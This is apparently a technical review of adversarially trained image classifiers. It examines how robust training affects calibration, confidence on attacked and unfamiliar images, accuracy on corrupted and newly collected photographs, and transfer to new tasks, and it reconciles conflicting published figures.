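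Two large studies of adversarially trained classifiers appear to disagree about calibration, even though both took their robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. One found that robust networks had about five times the calibration error of a standard network, while the other found that they had less than a third of a standard network's error. Their figures for robust networks are similar, so the conflict comes from the second study's figure for standard networks, which is too high to be an ordinary calibration error.

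### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a classifier's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

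Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images. Its confidence is 95% on 60 images, and it gets 54 of them right (90%). Its confidence is 60% on the other 40, and it gets 30 right (75%). The gaps are 5 and 15 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 points, usually written as 0.09 or 9%.

This classifier is overconfident on the first group of images and underconfident on the second. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so the two errors add up. If we compared only the average confidence (81%) with the overall accuracy (84%), the errors would partly cancel and leave a gap of 3 points.

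A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 70% has an ECE of zero.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction for a classifier that is generally too confident or not confident enough. It divides all the logits z (the raw class scores) by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

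$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. Researchers choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on a set of labelled images. The network was underconfident if that temperature is below 1 and overconfident if it is above 1.

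Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This does not change the top-ranked class, so clean and robust accuracy stay the same. Two networks can therefore be equally robust and have very different ECEs, so a difference in ECE between a robust and a standard network is more informative if it remains after rescaling.

### Opposite results from one leaderboard

Croce and colleagues measured ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images for the networks in their collection. The ℓ∞-robust networks had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for a standard network. They then rescaled each network with the temperature that minimized its ECE. This temperature was below one for nearly all of the robust networks, which means those networks had been underconfident. Rescaling greatly narrowed the gap between robust and standard networks but did not close it.

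The highest ECE, 70%, appears to belong to a network with an unusual design that normalizes both its internal features and the weights of its last layer. That network is right about 85% of the time, so an ECE of 70% implies an average confidence of only about 15%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. If the average ECE covers all 39 ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks in the collection, leaving this one out lowers it only to about 20%.

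The results for ℓ2-robust networks were similar. Only one of them fits the statement by Croce and colleagues that these networks can be better calibrated than a standard one until rescaling removes the advantage. Its ECE before rescaling was 1.41%, compared with 3.71% for the standard network. Another was slightly better than the standard network after rescaling, with an ECE of 1.00% compared with 1.11%. Most of the others were underconfident, and their calibration was worse than the standard network's both before and after rescaling.

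These are not matched pairs. The robust networks have many different architectures, and Croce and colleagues compared all of them with a single standard network. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, made a closer comparison. They took 71 robust networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and compared each with a standard network of the same architecture. For the 49 pairs on CIFAR-10, they reported these averages:

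| Test images | Mean ECE, standard networks | Mean ECE, robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Attacked with PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Attacked with Squares | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Squares is an attack that makes random changes within the budget until the network's answer flips, without using gradients.

The figure for robust networks on unaltered images, 0.19, is close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues found, but the figure for standard networks, 0.67, is far from their 4%.

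Differences in how the standard networks were trained could explain a small part of this. Grabinski and colleagues trained all the CIFAR standard networks with one recipe and no extra data, even when the robust partner had used extra data, which sometimes produced a weak baseline. A standard WRN-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 87.91% appears in five pairs, and in four of those the robust network has higher clean accuracy. Weak baselines cannot, however, explain an ECE of 0.67.

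### Why 0.67 cannot be an ordinary ECE

Within each bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence is an average over individual answers. A right answer given with 90% confidence contributes +0.1 to that average, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence contributes −0.9. The size of an average is never larger than the average size of its terms, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\le\;P(\text{wrong})\cdot o\;+\;P(\text{right})\cdot u$$

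where o is the average confidence on wrong answers, and u is the average amount by which confidence on right answers falls short of 100%.

The standard CIFAR-10 networks in the 49 pairs have an average clean accuracy of about 92%, so their wrong answers can contribute at most 0.08 to the ECE, even if the networks are certain of them all. For the ECE to reach 0.67, right answers would have to contribute at least 0.59, which means the networks' average confidence in them could be at most about 36% (1 − 0.59/0.92). Yet Grabinski and colleagues found that standard networks had high confidence in nearly all their answers, right and wrong. If confidence averaged 97% on right answers and 70% on wrong ones, for example, the ECE could be no higher than about 0.08.

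The reported ECE of the standard networks also changes surprisingly little under attack. It rises only from 0.67 to 0.68, although PGD reduces their accuracy from about 92% to almost nothing, which should greatly change the gap between their confidence and accuracy. When a network gets everything wrong, its ECE equals its average confidence, as Grabinski and colleagues point out, so 0.68 is believable for the attacked images. The figure for unaltered images is nearly the same, which suggests that it too mainly reflects confidence on wrong answers.

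The calculation may have left out how often a network is right or wrong. Grabinski and colleagues give a lower bound on ECE, which is the difference between the two terms above, P(wrong) × o and P(right) × u. Without the probabilities, this becomes the difference between o and u. A standard network with 70% confidence on wrong answers and 97% on right ones would then score 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67, and a robust network with 45% and 74% would score 0.45 − 0.26 = 0.19. With the probabilities included, the standard network would be overconfident by about 3 points and the robust one underconfident by about 17, which is close to what Croce and colleagues found.

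I chose those confidences to fit the reported averages, so they show only that the two studies could be consistent. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with an adjustable exponent p but do not say which value they used. Ordinary ECE has p = 1. With a very large p, the formula would give the largest gap in any bin. That gap could be high even for an accurate network, but under PGD it would probably be close to one, not 0.68. Grabinski and colleagues have released both sets of networks as a software package, so anyone could recompute the figures.

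Grabinski and colleagues' main conclusion does not depend on the disputed figure. They defined overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, the quantity o above, and found that it was consistently lower in robust networks. This is compatible with robust networks being underconfident in the usual sense, because a network that is less confident about everything is also less confident when it is wrong. By this definition, even a perfectly calibrated network has some overconfidence. For example, a network that is 80% confident on every image and gets 80% of them right has an overconfidence of 0.8. They also noted that robust networks were not always better calibrated on unaltered images.

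### The reproduction on ImageNet

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on calibration and eight other properties. Across all the models, robustness had no significant correlation with calibration error, and in eleven matched pairs the robust networks had slightly higher error on average. To see why their results differed from those of Grabinski and colleagues, who had found robust networks to be better calibrated, they repeated the comparison on a similar set of models. They used standard and robust versions of ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2, and the robust ones came from Salman and colleagues. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27 for the standard networks and 0.09 for the robust ones, so they concluded that they had reproduced the earlier finding.

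The average ECE of 0.27 in the reproduction does not fit their other results. In a separate check, they report an average ECE of 0.0396 for five standard residual networks, including ResNet18 and ResNet50. Those five ECEs add up to about 0.20, while the three in the reproduction add up to about 0.82. If both checks used the same ResNet18 and ResNet50, the third network in the reproduction, WRN-50-2, must have an ECE of at least 0.62, which would be extraordinary for a network with 78% accuracy.

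The full list of models contradicts this. It gives a combined error, the geometric mean of ECE and a related measure computed separately for each class. These values are much smaller than ordinary ECEs but can be compared with one another.

| Architecture | Combined error, standard | Combined error, robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| WRN-50-2 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 |

The standard WRN-50-2 has almost the same error as the standard ResNet50, and both are better calibrated than their robust counterparts. The reproduction probably used different versions of the standard networks, though Hesse and colleagues do not say which ones.

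The version matters because the same architecture often has several published sets of trained weights, and newer training recipes can change calibration a lot. Hesse and colleagues compared the five standard residual networks with versions trained by two newer recipes. Both recipes use longer training, stronger data augmentation and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The average ECE was 0.0845 with one recipe and 0.1025 with the other, more than twice the original 0.0396. In another family of small networks, MnasNet-0.75 has a combined error of 0.0185 and MnasNet-1 has one of 0.0022. The two differ little in size, so training is a more likely reason for the eightfold difference.

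Grabinski and colleagues' ImageNet comparison has a similar uncertainty. They took their standard networks from a public library and list the standard ResNet50's accuracy as 80.37% in one place and 76.13% in another. Hesse and colleagues list the original ResNet50's accuracy as 76% and that of versions trained with the newer recipes as 80%. If the 80% version was the baseline, the comparison combined the effect of adversarial training with that of a different recipe.

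Salman and colleagues trained their robust ImageNet networks with a plain recipe, so the best comparison is with a standard network trained the same way. The combined errors above are probably closer to that comparison than the reproduction is, and they favour the standard networks. However, they cover only two pairs of networks, and Hesse and colleagues did not rescale any of them.

### Why robust networks are underconfident

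Adversarial training lowers a network's confidence. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a network's confidence matches its accuracy on the inputs it trains on. In adversarial training, those inputs are attacked images, which the network often misclassifies. The training also keeps the network's outputs from changing much within the perturbation budget, so its confidence on the original image cannot be much higher than on the attacked copy. Because the network is right much more often on the original images, it is underconfident on them.

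The leaderboard figures allow a rough check. The 49 robust CIFAR-10 networks in Grabinski and colleagues' study have an average clean accuracy of about 87% and an average robust accuracy of about 57%. If a network's confidence matched its accuracy on attacked images and stayed the same on clean images, it would be underconfident by about 30 points on the clean ones. Confidence should rise a little when the attack is removed, so we would expect a figure somewhat below 30. Croce and colleagues measured an average ECE of 21 points. The check is rough because the two studies used overlapping but different sets of networks, and because networks usually fit their training images better than test images.

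The fitted temperatures provide better evidence. If this explanation is right, networks trained against a fixed budget should need temperatures below one, and most of them do. The only overconfident ℓ∞-robust network came from a method that tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary instead of training against a fixed budget. The overconfident ℓ2-robust networks came from that method and another of the same kind. These networks are robust without being underconfident, so underconfidence seems to come from how most robust networks are trained, not from robustness itself.

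If the explanation is right, networks should also be less underconfident when attacks cause fewer mistakes. The best ℓ2-robust network in the collection has a clean accuracy of 95.74% and a robust accuracy of 82.32%, a gap of only about 13 points. This is consistent with the finding that the one network with a lower ECE than the standard network before rescaling was ℓ2-robust. But most of the ℓ2-robust networks were still underconfident, and Croce and colleagues do not report whether they were less so on average.

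A single temperature would fully correct a network that was underconfident by the same factor on every image. Rescaling did not close the gap, so something else must contribute. Adversarial training may reduce confidence by different amounts on different images, for example by more on images close to a decision boundary, in which case a single temperature could not correct both those images and the ones far from a boundary.

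A more direct test would take a series of networks trained with increasing perturbation budgets ε and fit two temperatures for each network, one on unaltered images and one on attacked images. If the explanation is right, the temperature for unaltered images should fall as ε grows, while the temperature for attacked images should stay near one when the attack matches the one used in training.

### Calibration on images that are easy to attack

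Robustness also varies between images for a single network. An attacker can change the network's answer on some images with a tiny perturbation but needs a much larger one on others. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether standard networks are worse calibrated on the images that are easier to attack.

They used standard networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. For each test image, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's answer. They then ranked the images by perturbation size, divided them into ten equal groups, and measured accuracy, confidence and ECE on the original images in each group.

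Accuracy and confidence were both lower for images that were easier to attack, but accuracy dropped by more. The networks were therefore most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, while their ECE was close to zero on those that were hardest to attack. The main exception was ImageNet, where the easiest group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggested that the larger training set and less overfitting might be responsible. They also trained each network several times and found that its probabilities varied most between runs on easily attacked images.

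This pattern makes sense because easily attacked images lie close to a decision boundary, where a network's confidence should be low. But Qin and colleagues compared images within standard networks, so their result does not imply that making a network robust would improve its calibration. A robust network could have fewer images near a boundary and still be underconfident on every image.

Qin and colleagues used the pattern to improve calibration without training on attacked images. Their method builds on label smoothing, which replaces the usual training target of 100% for the correct class with something lower:

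$$\tilde p_r = p_r\,(1-\epsilon_r)+\frac{\epsilon_r}{Z}$$

Here p_r is the original label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), Z is the number of classes, and ε_r is the amount of smoothing, not a perturbation budget. With ten classes and ε_r = 0.2, the target is 82% for the correct class and 2% for each of the others. Ordinary label smoothing uses the same amount of smoothing for all training images. Qin and colleagues grouped the images by how easy they were to attack and gave each group r its own ε_r.

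The method set the target confidence for each group of training images automatically during training. After each pass through the data, it compared the network's confidence with its accuracy on validation images of similar difficulty. If the network had 90% confidence on those images but was right only 75% of the time, the method lowered the target for the corresponding training group by a fixed fraction of the 15-point difference. If the network was underconfident, it raised the target. This improved calibration more than earlier label-smoothing methods did on all three datasets, particularly on images that differed from the training data.

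Adversarial training also discourages confident predictions near decision boundaries, but it has no step that compares confidence with accuracy on ordinary images. It can therefore lower confidence too far, turning an overconfident network into an underconfident one.

### Confidence on attacked and unfamiliar images

Sometimes confidence is used mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well it does so with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A consistently underconfident network can still score well, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

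Grabinski and colleagues reported these values for CIFAR-10 networks with two architectures, PRN-18 (an 18-layer residual network) and WRN-28-10:

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRN-18, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PRN-18, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PRN-18, robust, with modified downsampling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WRN-28-10, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
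| WRN-28-10, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WRN-28-10, robust, with learned activation functions | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

On unaltered images, the standard networks separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the robust networks did. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 networks, the two kinds performed about equally well. Robust training therefore does not seem to improve confidence estimates on unaltered images, even by a measure that does not penalize underconfidence.

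The difference is large under PGD, where the standard network's AUROC of 0.094 means that it was nearly always more confident when it was wrong. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer changes, which usually pushes the network towards certainty in the wrong class. A robust network's output moves much less within the budget, so the attack cannot make it as confident in a wrong answer. A user could therefore catch many successful PGD attacks on a robust network by rejecting low-confidence answers.

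The advantage was smaller under Squares, an attack that stops as soon as the network's answer changes. The altered image therefore presumably lies just across a decision boundary, where any network's confidence tends to be low. This may be enough to explain why standard networks also did fairly well. Grabinski and colleagues suspected instead that robust networks had overfitted to gradient-based attacks like those used in training.

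The modified networks show that architecture matters too. One shrinks the image inside the network in a way that reduces distortion, and the other learns the shape of its activation functions during training. Both separated right and wrong answers better than the ordinary robust network of the same type. For PRN-18 on unaltered images, the modification closed most of the gap with standard training. These are single examples, and the robust networks were also trained differently, so the modifications may not account for all of the improvement.

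The AUROC also applies to selective classification, in which a classifier makes no prediction when its confidence is too low. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* introduces a selective classification benchmark that uses the same architectures, data augmentation and attacks throughout. This could separate the effect of adversarial training from the differences in training recipe that complicate the leaderboard comparisons.

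Images from outside the training classes are a different problem, because the classifier has no correct label for them. Ideally, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 should have low confidence when shown a photographed house number. Croce and colleagues tested whether confidence could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, textures and CIFAR-100 images. Many ℓ∞-robust networks did worse than the standard network. These networks were less confident in general, but this didn't help separate the two groups because it also applied to familiar images.

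Extra training data can help standard networks detect unfamiliar images, but Croce and colleagues found no similar benefit for the ℓ∞-robust networks. The ℓ2-robust networks generally detected unfamiliar images about as well as the standard one. One of them did better, but it had been explicitly trained to keep its confidence low on such images, even when an attacker tried to raise it.

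## Corrupted images, new photographs and new tasks

A deployed classifier will encounter images that differ from its training data because of noise, bad weather or a different way of collecting photographs. These differences are usually much larger than the changes used in adversarial training and are not chosen to fool the network, so it is not obvious that adversarial training should help. In comparisons between networks with the same architecture, it improves accuracy on images with noise and some kinds of blur but reduces accuracy on images with fog. It gives almost no advantage on newly collected photographs. It can make a network a better starting point for learning a new task, even when it makes the network worse at its original task.

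### Noise, blur and fog

CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses it to compare several versions of the same wide residual network, WRN-28-10. One had standard training, one was adversarially trained, one was trained on images with random Gaussian noise, and one had a filter in front of it that removed fine detail from every image. The table shows their accuracy on some of the corruptions, averaged over the five levels.

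| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained with noise | Fine detail filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.26% | 87.25% | 93.69% | 92.35% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 92.33% | 74.47% |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 68.81% | 83.08% | 59.99% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 80.46% | 87.70% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | 79.07% | 89.29% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 92.44% | 89.96% |
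| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 57.03% | 69.17% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 71.94% | 81.91% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.28% | 80.95% | 82.92% | 82.99% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the 15 corruptions and lowered it on the other seven. Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points on shot noise and 23 on glass blur, but fell by 17 on fog.

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. Mean accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but mean corruption error was about 8% worse. This measure, which researchers often use, divides a network's error on each corruption by the standard network's error and then averages the ratios. The standard network's error on fog was only 10%, so the adversarially trained network's 27% gives a ratio of 2.7, which outweighs large improvements on other corruptions.

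Yin and colleagues explained the pattern in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the image, like a sky that darkens towards the top, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, like film grain. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a larger share of it is high-frequency. Blurring mainly affects high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. If adversarial training makes a network ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, the network should do better on images with noise or blur and worse on images with fog or altered contrast.

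To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, each with the same ℓ2 norm, and measured each network's error rate. The standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network withstood high frequencies far better but was slightly worse at the very lowest. With random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many mistakes as the adversarially trained one.

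The filtered network provides more direct evidence because it differs from the standard network only in never receiving high frequencies. It too improved on noise and blur and got worse on fog and contrast. Its average accuracy was two points higher than the adversarially trained network's, so discarding fine detail can match the overall gain from adversarial training. The results for individual corruptions match only approximately, since the filter helped less against noise and more against blur.

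The frequency explanation works less well for fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. They suggested that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in a photograph. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo later measured frequency sensitivity from input gradients in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) and found that it depends on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method. The pattern in one CIFAR-10 network may therefore not hold for other datasets or architectures.

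AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, did much better than adversarial training in this comparison. It gave 86.13% average accuracy on the corruptions and 94.63% on fog, and it slightly raised clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes so that the model would not train on the test corruptions.

### A much smaller budget

Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 87.25%, which is typical of networks trained at the usual budget of 8/255. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) showed that this budget is a poor choice for corrupted images. An 18-layer residual network reached about 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with standard training, 73.8% with adversarial training at 8/255, and 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255.

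They attributed this to the loss of clean accuracy at larger budgets, since a network that makes more mistakes on ordinary images tends to make more on corrupted ones too. At 1/255, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. The table compares standard networks with adversarially trained ones at the best budget for each norm. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | ECE on corrupted images |
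|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

The gain is large on CIFAR-10 but less than one point on ImageNet-100. Kireev and colleagues tried many budgets for each network, and a difference that small could come from picking the best one. Accuracy on fog and contrast still fell on CIFAR-10, as the frequency explanation predicts.

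Calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also improved, even after temperature scaling, with an ECE of 6.7% at 1/255 compared with 11.3% for standard training. This is compatible with robust networks being underconfident on unaltered images, because standard networks make many more mistakes on corrupted images and are presumably overconfident there, so lower confidence helps. On ImageNet-100, however, ℓ∞ adversarial training made calibration worse.

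Kireev and colleagues also asked why adversarial training did better than training on random noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so random noise with standard deviation σ nearly always has an ℓ2 length close to σ√3072, or about 2.8 when σ is 0.05. A network trained only on images with this noise is trained on almost no images with less noise. Its loss was lowest on test images with nearly the same amount of noise as its training images, and higher on images with less noise, including unaltered ones. Adversarial training did not have this problem because it searches for the worst change anywhere within the budget.

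Adding noise to only half of the training images largely fixed the problem. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for the best adversarially trained network. The comparison somewhat favours random noise, because several of the test corruptions are kinds of noise. Still, a network can gain this much without training on adversarial examples.

Croce and colleagues found a similar pattern among the CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. Robust networks tended to do much better on CIFAR-10-C than standard ones, especially if they were trained with ℓ2 budgets. This fits the results for small budgets, because the usual ℓ2 budget allows much smaller changes overall than the usual ℓ∞ budget. But the leaderboard networks are not matched pairs, so they provide weaker evidence than Kireev and colleagues' comparison.

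On the full ImageNet dataset, adversarial training at the usual perturbation budgets clearly lowers accuracy on corrupted images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, measured accuracy averaged over 38 corruptions. A standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, scored 41.59%. Adversarially trained versions scored 32.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 23.93% at 8/255.

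Taori and colleagues also tested AdvProp, a method that avoids the loss. It trains on both unaltered and adversarial images and gives each kind its own normalization layers, which rescale the network's activations. They compared eight sizes of EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, with and without AdvProp. It raised accuracy on corrupted images at every size, by between 1.7 and 6.2 points, and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. For EfficientNet-B5, one of the larger networks, accuracy rose from 62.30% to 67.76% on corrupted images and from 83.63% to 84.30% on clean ones. Adversarial examples can therefore improve accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images if training does not sacrifice accuracy on ordinary ones.

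### New photographs

Corruptions are artificial changes to existing test images. Taori and colleagues also tested 204 ImageNet models on sets of unaltered photographs. One of these, ImageNetV2, was collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet, and nearly every model was less accurate on it than on the original ImageNet test set.

To compare models fairly, Taori and colleagues asked how accurate each one should be on the new photographs given its accuracy on the old ones. Among 78 standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They fitted a curve β to these models and defined a model's effective robustness as

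$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

For example, if standard models with 62% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 49% on the new photographs, an adversarially trained model that gets 62% and 52% has an effective robustness of 3 points. That model may still be worse than the standard network with the same architecture, which might get 76% and 63%. Taori and colleagues therefore also reported relative robustness, the model's accuracy on the new photographs minus that of the same network without the robust training, which is −11 points here. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

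On ImageNetV2, adversarially trained networks performed about as their clean accuracy predicted. The standard ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.13% and an effective robustness of −0.77 points. With adversarial training at 4/255, the figures were 62.42% and +0.53, and at 8/255 they were 47.91% and +1.35. These gains in effective robustness were far smaller than the losses of 14 and 28 points in clean accuracy. AdvProp, which kept clean accuracy high, changed effective robustness by less than a point at every network size.

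Across models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness under PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy were more accurate on two other sets of photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. They note, however, that robust accuracy on the leaderboard often rises with clean accuracy, so clean accuracy may explain their result.

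Adversarial training helped more with video. Taori and colleagues used short runs of nearly identical frames and counted a model as correct only if it classified every frame correctly. This resembles an adversarial attack because one misclassified frame is enough for failure. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points on one video dataset and 3.9 on the other, meaning that their answers were steadier from frame to frame than their clean accuracy would predict. Their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the standard network still got more runs entirely right on average.

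The clearest exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7, so it was more accurate on these images than a standard network. A likely reason is that a painting or sculpture keeps an object's outline but loses much of its natural texture. This network also had extra layers to remove noise from its internal activations, so adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement.

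### Training on a new task

So far, the classes have stayed the same and only the images have changed. In transfer learning, researchers take a network trained on one task, usually ImageNet, and adapt it to another task with less data. The method that takes less compute replaces the network's last layer and trains only that layer on the new task, so the new layer can only combine features that the network already computes. The other method continues to train the whole network.

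Salman and colleagues tried both methods with their standard and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 target datasets: aircraft, birds, cars, flowers, food, pets, textures, scenes, two general collections of objects, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, which suggested that the robust networks would do worse because they were less accurate on ImageNet.

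Robust networks did better than standard ones on new tasks in most cases. With fixed features, the best robust network had higher average accuracy than the best standard one on each of the 12 datasets, by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but by less than 0.3 points on textures, flowers and pets. The differences were much smaller when the whole network was trained further on the new dataset. The robust networks were then ahead on nine datasets, by at most 3 points, and level or slightly behind on the other three. Starting from a robust network also gave better results in detecting and outlining objects.

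These figures come from the architecture that worked best for each kind of network. The table shows results for a single architecture, ResNet-50, with fixed features at different ℓ2 budgets.

| Task | ε = 0 (standard) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original task) | 75.80% | 74.78% | 70.43% | 62.83% | 56.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 85.35% | 92.86% | 94.77% | 94.16% |
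| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 65.61% | 77.14% | 79.43% | 78.20% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 38.79% | 41.83% | 39.32% | 37.65% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.95% | 90.54% | 91.07% | 87.43% | 84.35% |
| Birds | 48.35% | 49.19% | 45.38% | 37.10% | 30.95% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.05% | 87.84% | 82.54% | 76.69% |

At a budget of 3, the network lost 13 points on ImageNet and 11 on birds but gained 15 on CIFAR-10. With the best of the nine budgets for each dataset, adversarial training gained more than two points on six of the 12 datasets and made a difference of less than one point on the other six. Salman and colleagues' claim that robust networks match or improve on standard ones therefore depends on choosing the budget for each task, and for many tasks the best budget is very small.

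Salman and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with six other architectures at a budget of 3, this time adapting the whole network. The adversarially trained DenseNet-161, the most accurate of the six, scored 0.8 points higher than its standard counterpart on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points higher on CIFAR-100, but lower on the other five datasets. Among networks trained at the same budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better. They concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness while reducing accuracy. All of these networks are convolutional, so the results may not apply to vision transformers.

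### An anomaly in the widest network

Salman and colleagues also reported that robust networks kept improving as they became wider, whereas standard networks levelled off or got worse. On birds, for example, doubling and then quadrupling the width of ResNet-50 raised the robust networks' accuracy at a budget of 3 from 37.10% to 38.23% and then 39.91%. The standard networks' accuracy fell from 48.35% to 47.54% and then 45.45%.

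However, the widest standard network may be a poor baseline. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 raised its accuracy from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10, from 57.68% to 72.88% on CIFAR-100 and from 45.45% to 50.72% on birds, while its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. A change of that size, spread evenly over an ImageNet image, moves each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step. In the three smaller networks, the same budget changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by no more than about 2.5 points, and lowered it in two of them.

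Resistance to such tiny changes is unlikely to add ten points on another task. Even very weak adversarial training may have another useful effect on a very wide network, or this particular standard network may be unusually bad for transfer. Training it again from several random starting points would help decide between these explanations. Until then, the finding about width is uncertain. So are some of the gains in the comparison of best networks, because the widest architecture produced many of the best robust results. The large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 appear at all four network sizes, so they do not depend on the widest architecture.

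### Why a network can lose on one task and gain on another

Salman and colleagues suggested that the best budget ε depends on how fine the differences between classes are. If two classes differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by an amount δ smaller than ε, a standard network can tell them apart but a network trained to ignore every change up to ε cannot. Bird species often differ in small markings, so features that ignore small changes make them harder to distinguish.

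CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and the ImageNet networks take images 224 pixels wide. Enlarging an image to this size turns each pixel into a block of about 7 by 7, which makes the ℓ2 distance between two images about seven times as large. A network trained at a perturbation budget that would hide the differences between kinds of bird can therefore still detect the differences between CIFAR-10 classes.

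They tested this by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The table shows the effect on three datasets for ResNet-50 with fixed features.

| Dataset | Images | ε = 0 (standard) | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Original | 90.92% | 87.84% | 82.54% |
| Pets | Shrunk and enlarged | 53.98% | 70.16% | 69.43% |
| Birds | Original | 48.35% | 45.38% | 37.10% |
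| Birds | Shrunk and enlarged | 13.85% | 23.08% | 22.98% |
| Food | Original | 65.49% | 62.86% | 58.90% |
| Food | Shrunk and enlarged | 36.46% | 46.16% | 46.45% |

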